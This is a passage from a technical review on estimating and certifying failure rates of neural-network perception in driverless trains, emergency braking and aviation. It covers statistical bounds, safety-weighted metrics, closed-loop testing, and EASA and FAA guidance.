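Combining several imperfect detectors can also reduce the testing needed. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) examines driverless freight trains on open tracks, where people and objects can get in the way. The train's control system uses neural networks only for perception, so engineers can certify most of the rest under existing railway standards.

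Peleska and colleagues analyse a network's layers and use its internal structure to divide the possible images into classes. They then use these classes in a statistical test to estimate the remaining probability of a wrong classification, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that a test must take the network's structure into account to justify claiming that it covered the whole network. A random sample of real scenes would give a valid limit without this analysis, so the classes mainly add evidence about coverage. Getting a failure rate from the classes also requires knowing how often each one occurs on the railway.

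They then calculate how often the whole obstacle detection function would fail dangerously. Their design has three modules with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state unless all three modules agree. For trains running at up to 120 km/h, the calculated rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour, even if every module relies on cameras. Showing this directly by testing would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3,400 years for one train.

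The calculation assumes that the modules fail independently. If each of the three modules misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if 1 obstacle in 1,000 stands in fog so dense that no camera can see it, all three miss at least 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hard case is likely to make both channels of a two-channel system fail. Peleska and colleagues note that adding radar or lidar can lower the rate further. Even then, a test of how often the modules fail together is still needed.

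### A certificate for emergency braking

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying a network in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and describes the disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check whether the network meets the limit. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

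RoMA makes many randomly disturbed copies of one image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong class for each copy. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often that confidence would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

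Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and the class "pedestrian detected". They borrow a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour from aviation. They consider glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, and weight each disturbance by how often it occurs. They present the example as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate.

gRoMA's largest omission is errors on undisturbed images, because it starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. Suppose the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, and disturbances hide another 0.1% of those it finds. The certified failure rate would be about 0.1%, while the true miss rate would be about 3.1%. The three disturbances change only image quality, so they also leave out changes to the scene, such as a wheelchair, an unfamiliar coat or a person half hidden by a parked van. Levy and Perl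 state that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the agreed domain, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

The limit of $10^{-9}$ applies to an hour of operation, but the procedure estimates a probability per disturbed image, and a camera at ten images a second produces 36,000 images an hour. The procedure takes its margin for sampling error from Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average of $n$ independent results is too low by $t$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Levy and Perl point out that developers can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. For $t = 10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence, they would need $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. The exact binomial bound would require 4.6 billion images without a failure, which is also far more than any labelled collection contains.

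RoMA uses a bell curve to calculate tiny probabilities from a modest number of copies, but a probability of $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a few thousand copies provide almost no evidence about the curve's shape. Separating the two stages is still a good idea, because it makes someone state the acceptable rate publicly before the developer measures anything. For a limit like 5%, an ordinary test on independent labelled pedestrians would work better for the second stage.

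### Tuning against the test set

The test-set bound holds for a network that the developers chose without looking at the test data. Suppose a team trains 20 detectors, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests each one on 59 pedestrians. Each detector has a 4.9% chance of finding all 59. If the detectors' misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%, and the team would release that detector with a false claim that its miss rate is below 5%.

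The team can correct for this if it knows how many detectors it compared. With 50 candidates, it divides the allowed 5% risk of a false claim by 50, which leaves 0.1% for each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 6.9, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 69,000 pedestrians instead of 30,000. The increase is modest because the required number of pedestrians grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

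This correction no longer works if engineers look at the people the detector missed, add similar images to the training data and test again on the same set. Each round fits the detector more closely to those people, and the candidates were not listed before testing began. It is hard to say how much harm this does in practice. Recht and colleagues found little sign that a decade of reuse had made the ImageNet test set unreliable for comparing networks. But small errors can leave a ranking unchanged and still matter for a detector close to its limit. The safe course is to use the test set only once, for the release decision.

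### Simulated and hand-picked cases

Test teams prefer difficult scenes because they reveal more failures per hour of work. The maker then has to reweight the results by condition before using them to support a failure-rate claim.

Suppose the detector misses 10 of 1,000 pedestrians in ordinary scenes and 200 of 1,000 in strong glare. The miss rate across all 2,000 is 10.5%, but if glare accounts for only 2% of encounters in deployment, weighting the two rates accordingly gives 1.4%. Combining separate upper limits for the two groups with the same weights gives an overall upper limit of about 2.2% at 95% confidence. Most of the gap between 1.4% and 2.2% comes from uncertainty about the ordinary scenes, which carry 98% of the weight, so testing ten times as many glare scenes would hardly lower the limit.

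If engineers collected scenes because an earlier detector failed on them, they cannot use those scenes to estimate a new detector's failure rate, even with weighting. Nobody knows how often such scenes occur, and they test the old detector's weaknesses more than the new one's.

Simulation removes the shortage of trials but adds a different error. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, a developer of driverless cars, had driven over 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. With that many simulated trials, the sampling error almost disappears, but the measured failure rate still applies to simulated pedestrians. If a detector misses 4% of simulated pedestrians on rainy nights and 16 of 200 real ones (8%) in the same conditions, the simulation underestimates the miss rate by about half. The maker needs the trials with real pedestrians to discover this error.

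Simulated results can also serve as prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simulated driving without failures should raise the assessor's confidence that the system meets the target before road tests begin. By the formula above, raising that confidence from 80% to 90% would cut the number of real pedestrians needed from 38 to 19. Whether the simulation justifies that increase depends on how well the simulator's earlier predictions matched real tests.

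## Which perception errors make the whole system unsafe?

In an emergency braking system, a miss is dangerous if the network fails to detect a person in the car's path until it is too late to stop, and a false alarm is dangerous if it makes the car brake hard for no reason. Mean average precision (mAP) gives these errors no more weight than harmless ones. Engineers can derive a limit on a network's miss rate from a safety objective for the whole system, but they can't tell much about safety from a per-image limit unless they also measure how long misses last.

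### Why a higher score can mean a more dangerous detector

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) distinguishes a network error, such as a missed object, from a failure of the whole driving system, such as unnecessary braking. Not every error causes a failure, and mAP does not distinguish the ones that do. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that missing a distant parked car counts as much as missing a car that brakes sharply just ahead.

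Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 50 of 1,000 people, 5 of whom are in the car's lane and less than 30 metres away. A new version misses 35, but 10 of them are in the lane and within that distance. The miss rate has fallen from 5% to 3.5%, while the number of potentially fatal misses has doubled. Averaging over classes can also hide a loss. With ten classes, a gain of 10 points on cars and a loss of 5 points on pedestrians raises mAP by half a point if the other classes stay the same.

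*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception, describes a car approaching a junction. The car's perception module fails to detect another car coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the safety score for objects falls from 0.74 to 0.04, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

False alarms may affect driving more often than misses do. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested a planner (the software that chooses the car's path) on 1,440 moments from recorded drives. The planner received either the true objects or those that a low-compute or full detector would report. Its safety loss changed in only 45 moments, and in only 6 once detections that matched no real object were removed. However, ordinary drives contain few emergencies, so the result does not show that misses are harmless.

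### From an aircraft's safety objective to a miss rate per image

Pai shows how to derive a limit for a network from a safety objective. In the example, a system looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they approach a restricted area. The pilots also look for the signs, so a faulty warning counts as a minor hazard, and the objective is at most one per 1,000 flight hours.

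Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would cause the hazard, to divide such an objective among components. Pai adopts a figure from an earlier assessment, which allowed signs to go undetected on 4 flights in 10,000. Halving this to account for an average of two signs per flight gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

Pai then reduces the module to a simple model. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network produces a hit or a miss for each of 12 images, and a fixed rule confirms the sign if at least 6 are hits, in any order. The number of images follows from the aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time. If the misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the module fails to confirm the sign with probability

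$$\Pr(\text{not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals the objective when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets a slightly stricter limit of 0.1 for tests, which gives the following requirements.

| Quantity | Required value |
|---|---|
| Probability of not confirming a sign, per taxi operation | below 0.0002 |
| Hits needed to confirm a sign | 6 of 12 |
| Generalisation error | at most 12.4% |
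| Miss rate on test images | at most 10% |
| Recall on test images | at least 90% |
| Share of misses in a group of 12 images | at most 18.7% |

The last figure is the expected number of misses, 1.2, plus one standard deviation, all divided by 12. Pai also uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that estimating the error to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent images, with a 0.1% risk that the estimate is off by more.

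A network that misses one image in ten can meet an objective of one failure in 5,000 if its errors are independent, but correlated errors can make it miss that target. If all 12 images of a sign gave the same result, the module would fail 10% of the time, 500 times the objective. Much weaker correlation can also push failures above the permitted rate. If glare hid one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per image, but would cause failures at five times the permitted rate.

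Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and argues that the model only sets the requirements. Engineers must check these requirements, including the first, on realistic sequences. That is a fair reply, but it loses much of the reduction in testing, because checking the first requirement directly takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The limit per image is mainly useful for rejecting weak networks early.

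The analysis also leaves out false alarms, and Pai says this makes the requirements too optimistic. Confirming a sign after 4 hits instead of 6 would let the system tolerate a higher miss rate, but false detections could then trigger a warning more easily.

### How long a miss lasts

The pedestrian detector processes ten images a second, and a car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres in one second. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in each frame. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second is $0.05^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they are fully correlated, it is 5%. The table shows some cases in between, assuming that the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the pedestrian in the previous frame.

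| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 150 |
| 95% | 1 in 32 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 20 |

The miss rate per frame is 5% in every row, so it cannot show which row describes the detector. The maker has to measure directly how long misses last, for example by recording the longest run of misses in each encounter while the pedestrian is close enough to matter.

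How long a run of missed detections the car can tolerate depends on its other software. A tracker keeps recently detected objects in memory, which covers short gaps. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Shorter gaps can also be dangerous. In highway simulations for *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of simulations.

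### Weighting errors by their consequences

The simplest safety-related score counts only errors within a certain distance, as Borg and colleagues did with their 50-metre limit for missed pedestrians. Time to collision also accounts for speed by dividing the distance by the closing speed. A pedestrian 50 metres ahead is 3 seconds away at 60 km/h but 6 seconds away at 30 km/h.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. For braking, this could be the deceleration $v^2/(2d)$ that stops a car travelling at speed $v$ within distance $d$. At 60 km/h, a car that first detects a pedestrian at 35 metres must brake at 4.0 m/s². The required deceleration rises to 6.9 m/s² at 20 metres and 9.9 m/s² at 14 metres, which is about the limit on dry asphalt. Missing the pedestrian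 at 80 metres adds little to the required deceleration if the detector finds them at 60 metres.

Some position errors are also more dangerous than others. If the rear of a truck is 10 metres ahead, a predicted box that starts at 11 metres is more dangerous than one that starts at 9, though both may have the same IoU. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalises a box for leaving part of the object uncovered or for being too far away, but not for being too large or too close. The paper averages this score with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard measure that combines mAP with the accuracy of position, size, direction and speed. Two of the detectors tested, PGD and BEVFusion, did well on the standard measures but less well on the safety-related one.

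Philion and colleagues let a planner determine the weights. They trained a network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. They then ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compared the predicted positions $x_t$ over the next few seconds:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_t \mid \text{true objects})\,\|\,p(x_t \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

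$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping when the detector reports a child in the lane, but 5% when the detector misses the child. The divergence is then 2.4. If missing a distant parked car changes the probability of stopping from 2% to 1%, the divergence is 0.004.

When Philion and colleagues removed nearby or fast-moving vehicles from the detections, PKL got much worse, while NDS hardly changed. They also chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked two sets of errors in opposite orders, and asked people which set was more dangerous. In 79% of the 730 responses, people chose the set that PKL ranked as worse, although some comments suggest that not everyone understood the task.

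PKL has a weakness as a safety score, because it measures any change of plan, including harmless ones. It also inherits the planner's faults. This planner's most likely position was off by 1.27 metres on average. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that such scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and therefore recommends verifying the planner before using it to judge perception.

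### Do offline scores predict how a car drives?

An offline or open-loop test compares a network's outputs with recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on those outputs, and its actions affect what its sensors record next. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. Steering error on recorded drives was only weakly related to the share of trips the car completed. Two networks had similar errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which barely affected its average error.

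Adding images from two sideways-facing cameras made the offline test more informative, because the test then covered views from a car that has strayed from the ideal path.

Detection scores have predicted driving performance better. Schreier, Renz and colleagues connected 16 lidar detectors to the same planner in a simulator and counted collisions (*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for complete driving systems on two benchmarks, the largely open-loop NAVSIM and the closed-loop Bench2Drive (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

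| Source | Offline score | Closed-loop result | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering error, one camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | Collisions | 0.903 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision, weighted towards near objects | Collisions | 0.955 |
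| Schreier and colleagues | Change in the planned path | Collisions | 0.770 |
| Liao and colleagues | mAP | Collision rate | 0.699 |
| Liao and colleagues | NDS with the safety-related score | Collision rate | 0.925 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM total score | Driving score | 0.90 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM collision score | Driving score | 0.45 |

So ordinary average precision predicts collisions fairly well, and giving more weight to near objects helps. The planner-based score did worse than both, which is evidence against relying on such scores alone. But Schreier and colleagues measured how far the planned path moved and did not test PKL itself. They also used only one planner and included a half-trained version of every detector. That wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among the good detectors that the maker of the braking system would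 choose from.

The result for NAVSIM's total score comes from only eight systems. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems for the older measure, which is the distance between the planned path and a human driver's. Calculating the correlation from their listed results gives about −0.14, but neither value shows a reliable relationship.

Bench2Drive's driving score doesn't measure only safety either, since it multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. A system called SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM collision score of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that fits poorly with their own statement that the test version they used reports slow driving separately.

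A driving network with better offline safety scores can drive worse. *iPad* (2025) tested two versions of a driving network, each at 20 stages of training. Networks with better open-loop scores for collisions and time to collision tended to drive worse in closed loop. The researchers suggest this was because the other cars in the open-loop test followed their recorded paths and did not react.

Newer tests are designed to resemble real driving more closely while using fewer resources. The second version of NAVSIM adds a planning step that uses artificial images of what the car would see after following its first plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that results from this kind of test correlate strongly with closed-loop results. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, the first version of NAVSIM is best regarded as open-loop.

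### When one network does everything

An end-to-end driving network maps sensor data directly to a planned path or to steering and braking commands. If it does not output pedestrian detections, it has no pedestrian miss rate for the maker to limit to 5%. The maker would have to limit driving errors instead, such as failures to brake when needed.

Many end-to-end networks still produce an intermediate list of detected objects, which developers can score. But the list may not contain everything the planner uses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that one such network, UniAD, responds internally to road users that its tracker has missed.

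A network can also hit an object it has detected. Across the planners in that study, detected objects accounted for 71% to 85% of collisions and undetected ones for 10.6% to 20.7%. The study counted an object as detected if the predicted centre was within 2 metres of the true one, so some of the detected objects may have been badly misplaced.

Better perception can still make such a network safer. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, another end-to-end network, with an extra penalty for boxes that fail to cover the side of an object nearest the car. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its NDS, a standard detection score, also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer choosing by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. The test used recorded drives, so the result needs confirming in closed loop.

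### Component targets or whole-system tests

The arguments for component targets are mainly practical. Detection errors are common enough to count, and developers can measure them on real images without building the rest of the car. In the comparison by Schreier and colleagues, computing offline scores took about four minutes, while driving one detector through the simulated routes took three days. A component target also gives the supplier of a camera module a specific requirement to meet.

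Advocates of whole-system tests argue that the danger often comes from how components interact. A planner can compensate for an early missed detection by replanning, but a tracker can make a brief miss last longer. No score for the detector alone measures both effects. However, system tests usually rely on simulated images, and their results apply only to the combination of detector, tracker and controller tested.

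A closed-loop test can at least isolate how perception errors affect braking. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested a simulated car on 155 routes, three times each. A separate program controlled the steering and target speed without information about other road users, so only the braking controller depended on perception. The study counted missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and runs with a preventable collision. The maker could adopt the same measures.

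The two kinds of evidence work best together because simulation shows which errors matter and real images show how often they occur. The maker could hide a simulated pedestrian for increasingly long periods until the car no longer stops in time. Suppose the car can lose ten frames and still stop, but its controller ignores an object until it has appeared in four consecutive frames, as the planner did in the tests by Schreier and colleagues. The detector can then miss at most about six or seven frames in a row. If the maker allows a longer run of misses in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 independent real encounters without such a run. After changing the controller, the maker would have to repeat the simulation and recount the runs, but it could reuse the labelled encounters.

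## How does aviation certification use generalisation evidence?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers seeking approval for a machine-learning function to provide a generalisation bound. For networks that interpret camera images, theoretical bounds are too loose to support most safety claims, so developers still have to rely on tests with labelled images from the intended conditions. As of September 2026, there appears to be no public record of a certified aircraft function that depends on a learned perception network.

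### How a regulator came to ask for a bound

Aviation authorities approve ordinary software largely by checking how engineers developed it. The engineers trace each requirement to lines of code and show that their tests run all of that code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this does not work for a neural network. Nobody chose its individual weights to meet a particular requirement, and every input exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The developer therefore needs other evidence that the network works on inputs that were not tested.

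EASA began to look for such evidence with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a landing guidance system as its example. It produced a development process shaped like a W. Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds steps for data and training:

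1. The developers collect and label data that match the requirements.
2. They choose the measures of performance and the candidate networks, then train and compare the networks on training and validation data.
3. They evaluate the one network they have chosen on the test data, and pass its performance guarantees and failure cases to the safety assessment.
4. They transfer the network to the aircraft's computer and check it again there.
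5. An independent check confirms that they used the data correctly throughout.

A second project, which ended in May 2021, examined a camera system that detects other aircraft. The report on it, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), adds two conditions for a generalisation guarantee to hold in flight. First, the guarantee must still hold after engineers transfer the network to the aircraft. If they round its weights to fit a smaller computer, for example, the network that flies differs slightly from the one that was tested. Second, the inputs in flight must come from the distribution that the developers identified beforehand, so the report also covers monitors that detect out-of-distribution images.

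Cima and colleagues also clarify a passage in the first report that could be read as suggesting that developers use the test data while choosing a network. They say developers may test several networks on the same data, but only under careful control.

### What Objective LM-04 requires

EASA drew on both projects for its first guidance on machine learning, which it opened for comment in April 2021. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the draft identified generalising to unseen operational data as the main challenge. EASA published a fuller version in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person and may make decisions under human oversight.

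EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. The paper is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it in the documents that set out what a particular applicant has to show.

Much of the paper concerns learning assurance, EASA's name for the activities that give confidence in a trained model. Among other things, these activities must show that the model "provides sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". To this end, Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalization bounds", as Bezzecchi and colleagues put it. EASA's conference slides (2024) summarise how LM-04 fits with other objectives.

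| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate |
| LM-02 | Set requirements for robustness and stability |
| LM-04 | Quantify how well the model generalises, in a form that can support the safety case |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test data |
| LM-13 | Check the model's robustness in adverse conditions |
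| LM-14 | Check the expected generalisation bound against the test data |

Suppose the maker of the braking system had to meet LM-04 and LM-14. Its training data give a PAC-Bayes bound of 9.9%, as in the earlier example, and the detector misses 300 of 10,000 independent test pedestrians, or 3%. This result is consistent with the bound, so the maker could claim to have met both objectives. However, only the test shows that the detector meets the 5% limit, because it puts the miss rate below about 3.3% at 95% confidence, while the bound is above the limit.

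A looser bound would have passed the LM-14 check even more easily. A bound of 60% would be consistent with almost any detector a company might consider selling. The check is hard to pass only if the bound is close to the error the developer expects.

EASA acknowledges in objective LM-04 that theoretical bounds can be loose, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (2026). Bezzecchi and colleagues write that developers typically meet the objective by combining extensive testing on varied data with theoretical analysis, such as complexity measures or proofs of robustness. For a large perception network, nearly all of the numerical evidence has to come from testing.

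LM-04 also depends on DM-08, because a bound computed from images of dry runways does not cover wet ones, even if the ODD includes rain.

### An estimate before training and a check afterwards

EASA published a draft of the next version, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention, and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning. Christensen and colleagues report that it also splits LM-04 into two objectives, S-LM-06 for an estimate of generalisation before training and SU-LM-14 for a check after training.

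A rough calculation shows how different these two tasks are. Before training, a guarantee from theory has to cover every network in the family $H$. To keep the true error within $t$ of the measured error with probability $1-\delta$, the simplest bound requires

$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

independent examples. For the earlier example of a network with 471,000 parameters, keeping the true error within 1 percentage point of the training error would take about 52 billion labelled images.

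After training, the developer has only one network to test, so $\ln|H|$ is zero. At 95% confidence, the same formula gives about 15,000 test images, which a company could realistically label.

Before training, a forecast of the miss rate would be more useful to the maker of the pedestrian detector than a guarantee. The maker could train earlier detectors on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 images, see how the miss rate falls, and extrapolate to the planned amount of data. The forecast would help it decide how many images to collect. Only a test of the finished detector could support the safety case, so it makes sense for EASA to separate the two objectives.

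### What MLEAP tested

EASA also commissioned research on how developers could meet its objectives. The project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the EU. LNE, a French testing laboratory, carried it out with the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe three aviation uses of machine learning.

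| Task | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | Recordings with different accents and background noise | 10% of words wrong |
| Finding lightning and dent damage on aircraft | Photographs taken indoors and outdoors | 95% accuracy |
| Collision avoidance for drones | Tables of situations and the correct advice | Complete agreement with the tables |

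The researchers tried many of their methods on simple public datasets, such as MNIST, before applying them to aviation data. Only the damage inspection task uses images, and it takes place during maintenance, not in flight.

Its target also shows why the choice of measure matters. If 3% of the photographs show damage, a network that never reports damage is right on 97% of them and beats the 95% target. EASA's slides emphasise true positives, which suggests the intended measure is the share of damage found, but they give the figure as about 90% in one place and more than 95% in another.

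Galibert and colleagues reviewed the existing types of generalisation bound and warned developers against misreading them. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, as Jiang and colleagues had found for a bound based on spectral norms. MLEAP's list of common mistakes also includes splitting the data poorly and using training objectives that do not suit the task.

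The findings on data are arguably more important for perception. Galibert and colleagues drew on more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors. The tools' results were useful hints, but experts had to interpret them.

A developer can calculate a 95% confidence limit from 15,000 test images, but no tool in the project could certify that those images represent the ODD. This limits what any generalisation figure can show. Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases in the data.

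### Why collision avoidance can do without an estimate

MLEAP's collision-avoidance task differs from perception because engineers already have a table of right answers. ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems, bases its advice on the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers calculate the best advice for each combination in advance. These tables are too big for current aircraft computers. One table takes up more than 2 GB even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

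A neural network can store most of this information in much less space, but it makes some mistakes. Christensen and colleagues correct them with a Safety Net, which uses a second, smaller table. They run the network on every entry of the original table and store the entries it gets wrong in the smaller one. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

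Suppose the original table has a million entries and the network gets 97% of them right. The small table then holds the other 30,000, and the combined system agrees with the original on all million. Generalisation error, defined as the average error over inputs weighted by how often each occurs, is therefore zero for any operational profile, and nobody has to estimate it from a sample.

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to two simplified, open-source systems, one that tells pilots to turn and one that tells them to climb or descend. Their best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units each and got at least 97% of entries right. The networks and the small tables together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for turns, and more than ten times less for climbs and descents.

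This guarantee covers only the points listed in the table, and real aircraft are usually somewhere between them. An earlier version of the method addressed this by proving that the network gives suitable advice throughout small boxes between the points. It divided a reduced problem, with both aircraft at constant speeds, into 304,000 boxes. The new study also fixes both speeds in the turning system, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones it compressed. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table, so if a sensor reports the other aircraft in the wrong place, the system will give the advice for that wrong position.

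A camera network cannot use this method, partly because there are too many possible images. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, there are more than $10^{24{,}000}$ possible greyscale images. More fundamentally, there is no existing table of which images show a runway or a pedestrian, so people have to label them one at a time.

Storing the network's known mistakes would not help either. If the pedestrian detector misses someone in one frame, a stored correction works only for a frame with exactly the same pixels. In the next frame, the person has moved, the light has changed slightly and the sensor noise is different.

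Not every safety claim requires proof that a network is right on every input. Pai's system for detecting runway signs, for example, could tolerate an error rate of 12.4% per image if the errors were independent. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite test can provide such proof. They are right about what finite tests can prove, but for perception the realistic aim is to limit how often the network is wrong and design the rest of the system to cope with those errors.

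### From guidance to European rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a first step towards turning its guidance into rules. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The agency's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses Issue 02 of the guidance, which contains LM-04, as the starting point for the rules.

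The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and covers AI across all industries. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Article 108 connects the Act to aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA (2026) says the Act must fit with existing aviation safety rules and certification processes. The proposed specifications are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into ones that aviation engineers and inspectors can use.

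NPA 2025-07 covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the NPA provides a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build it into the regulations for particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first.

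Developers can apply for approval before the rules are final. EASA already uses its concept papers in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product where existing rules do not cover a new technology. An applicant may therefore have to provide generalisation evidence now, although no general regulation requires it yet.

### The American approach and the joint standard

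The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications instead of general guidance. When existing methods do not suit a new technology, the FAA and the applicant agree on what evidence is acceptable and record the agreement in an Issue Paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, describe how Collins used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design and ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an Issue Paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements.

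In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six properties that developers should address:

- how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
- the expected error when the model is in use
- the statistical confidence in the model's output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

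The third and fourth properties together are close to what a test-set bound provides. EASA would accept more kinds of theoretical argument in principle, but for a large perception network, both authorities would probably examine much the same test results.

EASA and the FAA differ over how much the development process should count. Two standards bodies, SAE in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It follows the W-shaped process and uses EASA's idea of learning assurance. The FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. That concern is reasonable for a perception network, because a team can follow every step of a process carefully and still produce a detector that misses too many people.

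EASA's main worry is that the standard may not be ready in time for EASA's own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that the first release was planned for mid-2026, but in August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming. With a common standard, developers would not have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

### Which functions have approval, and for what risks?

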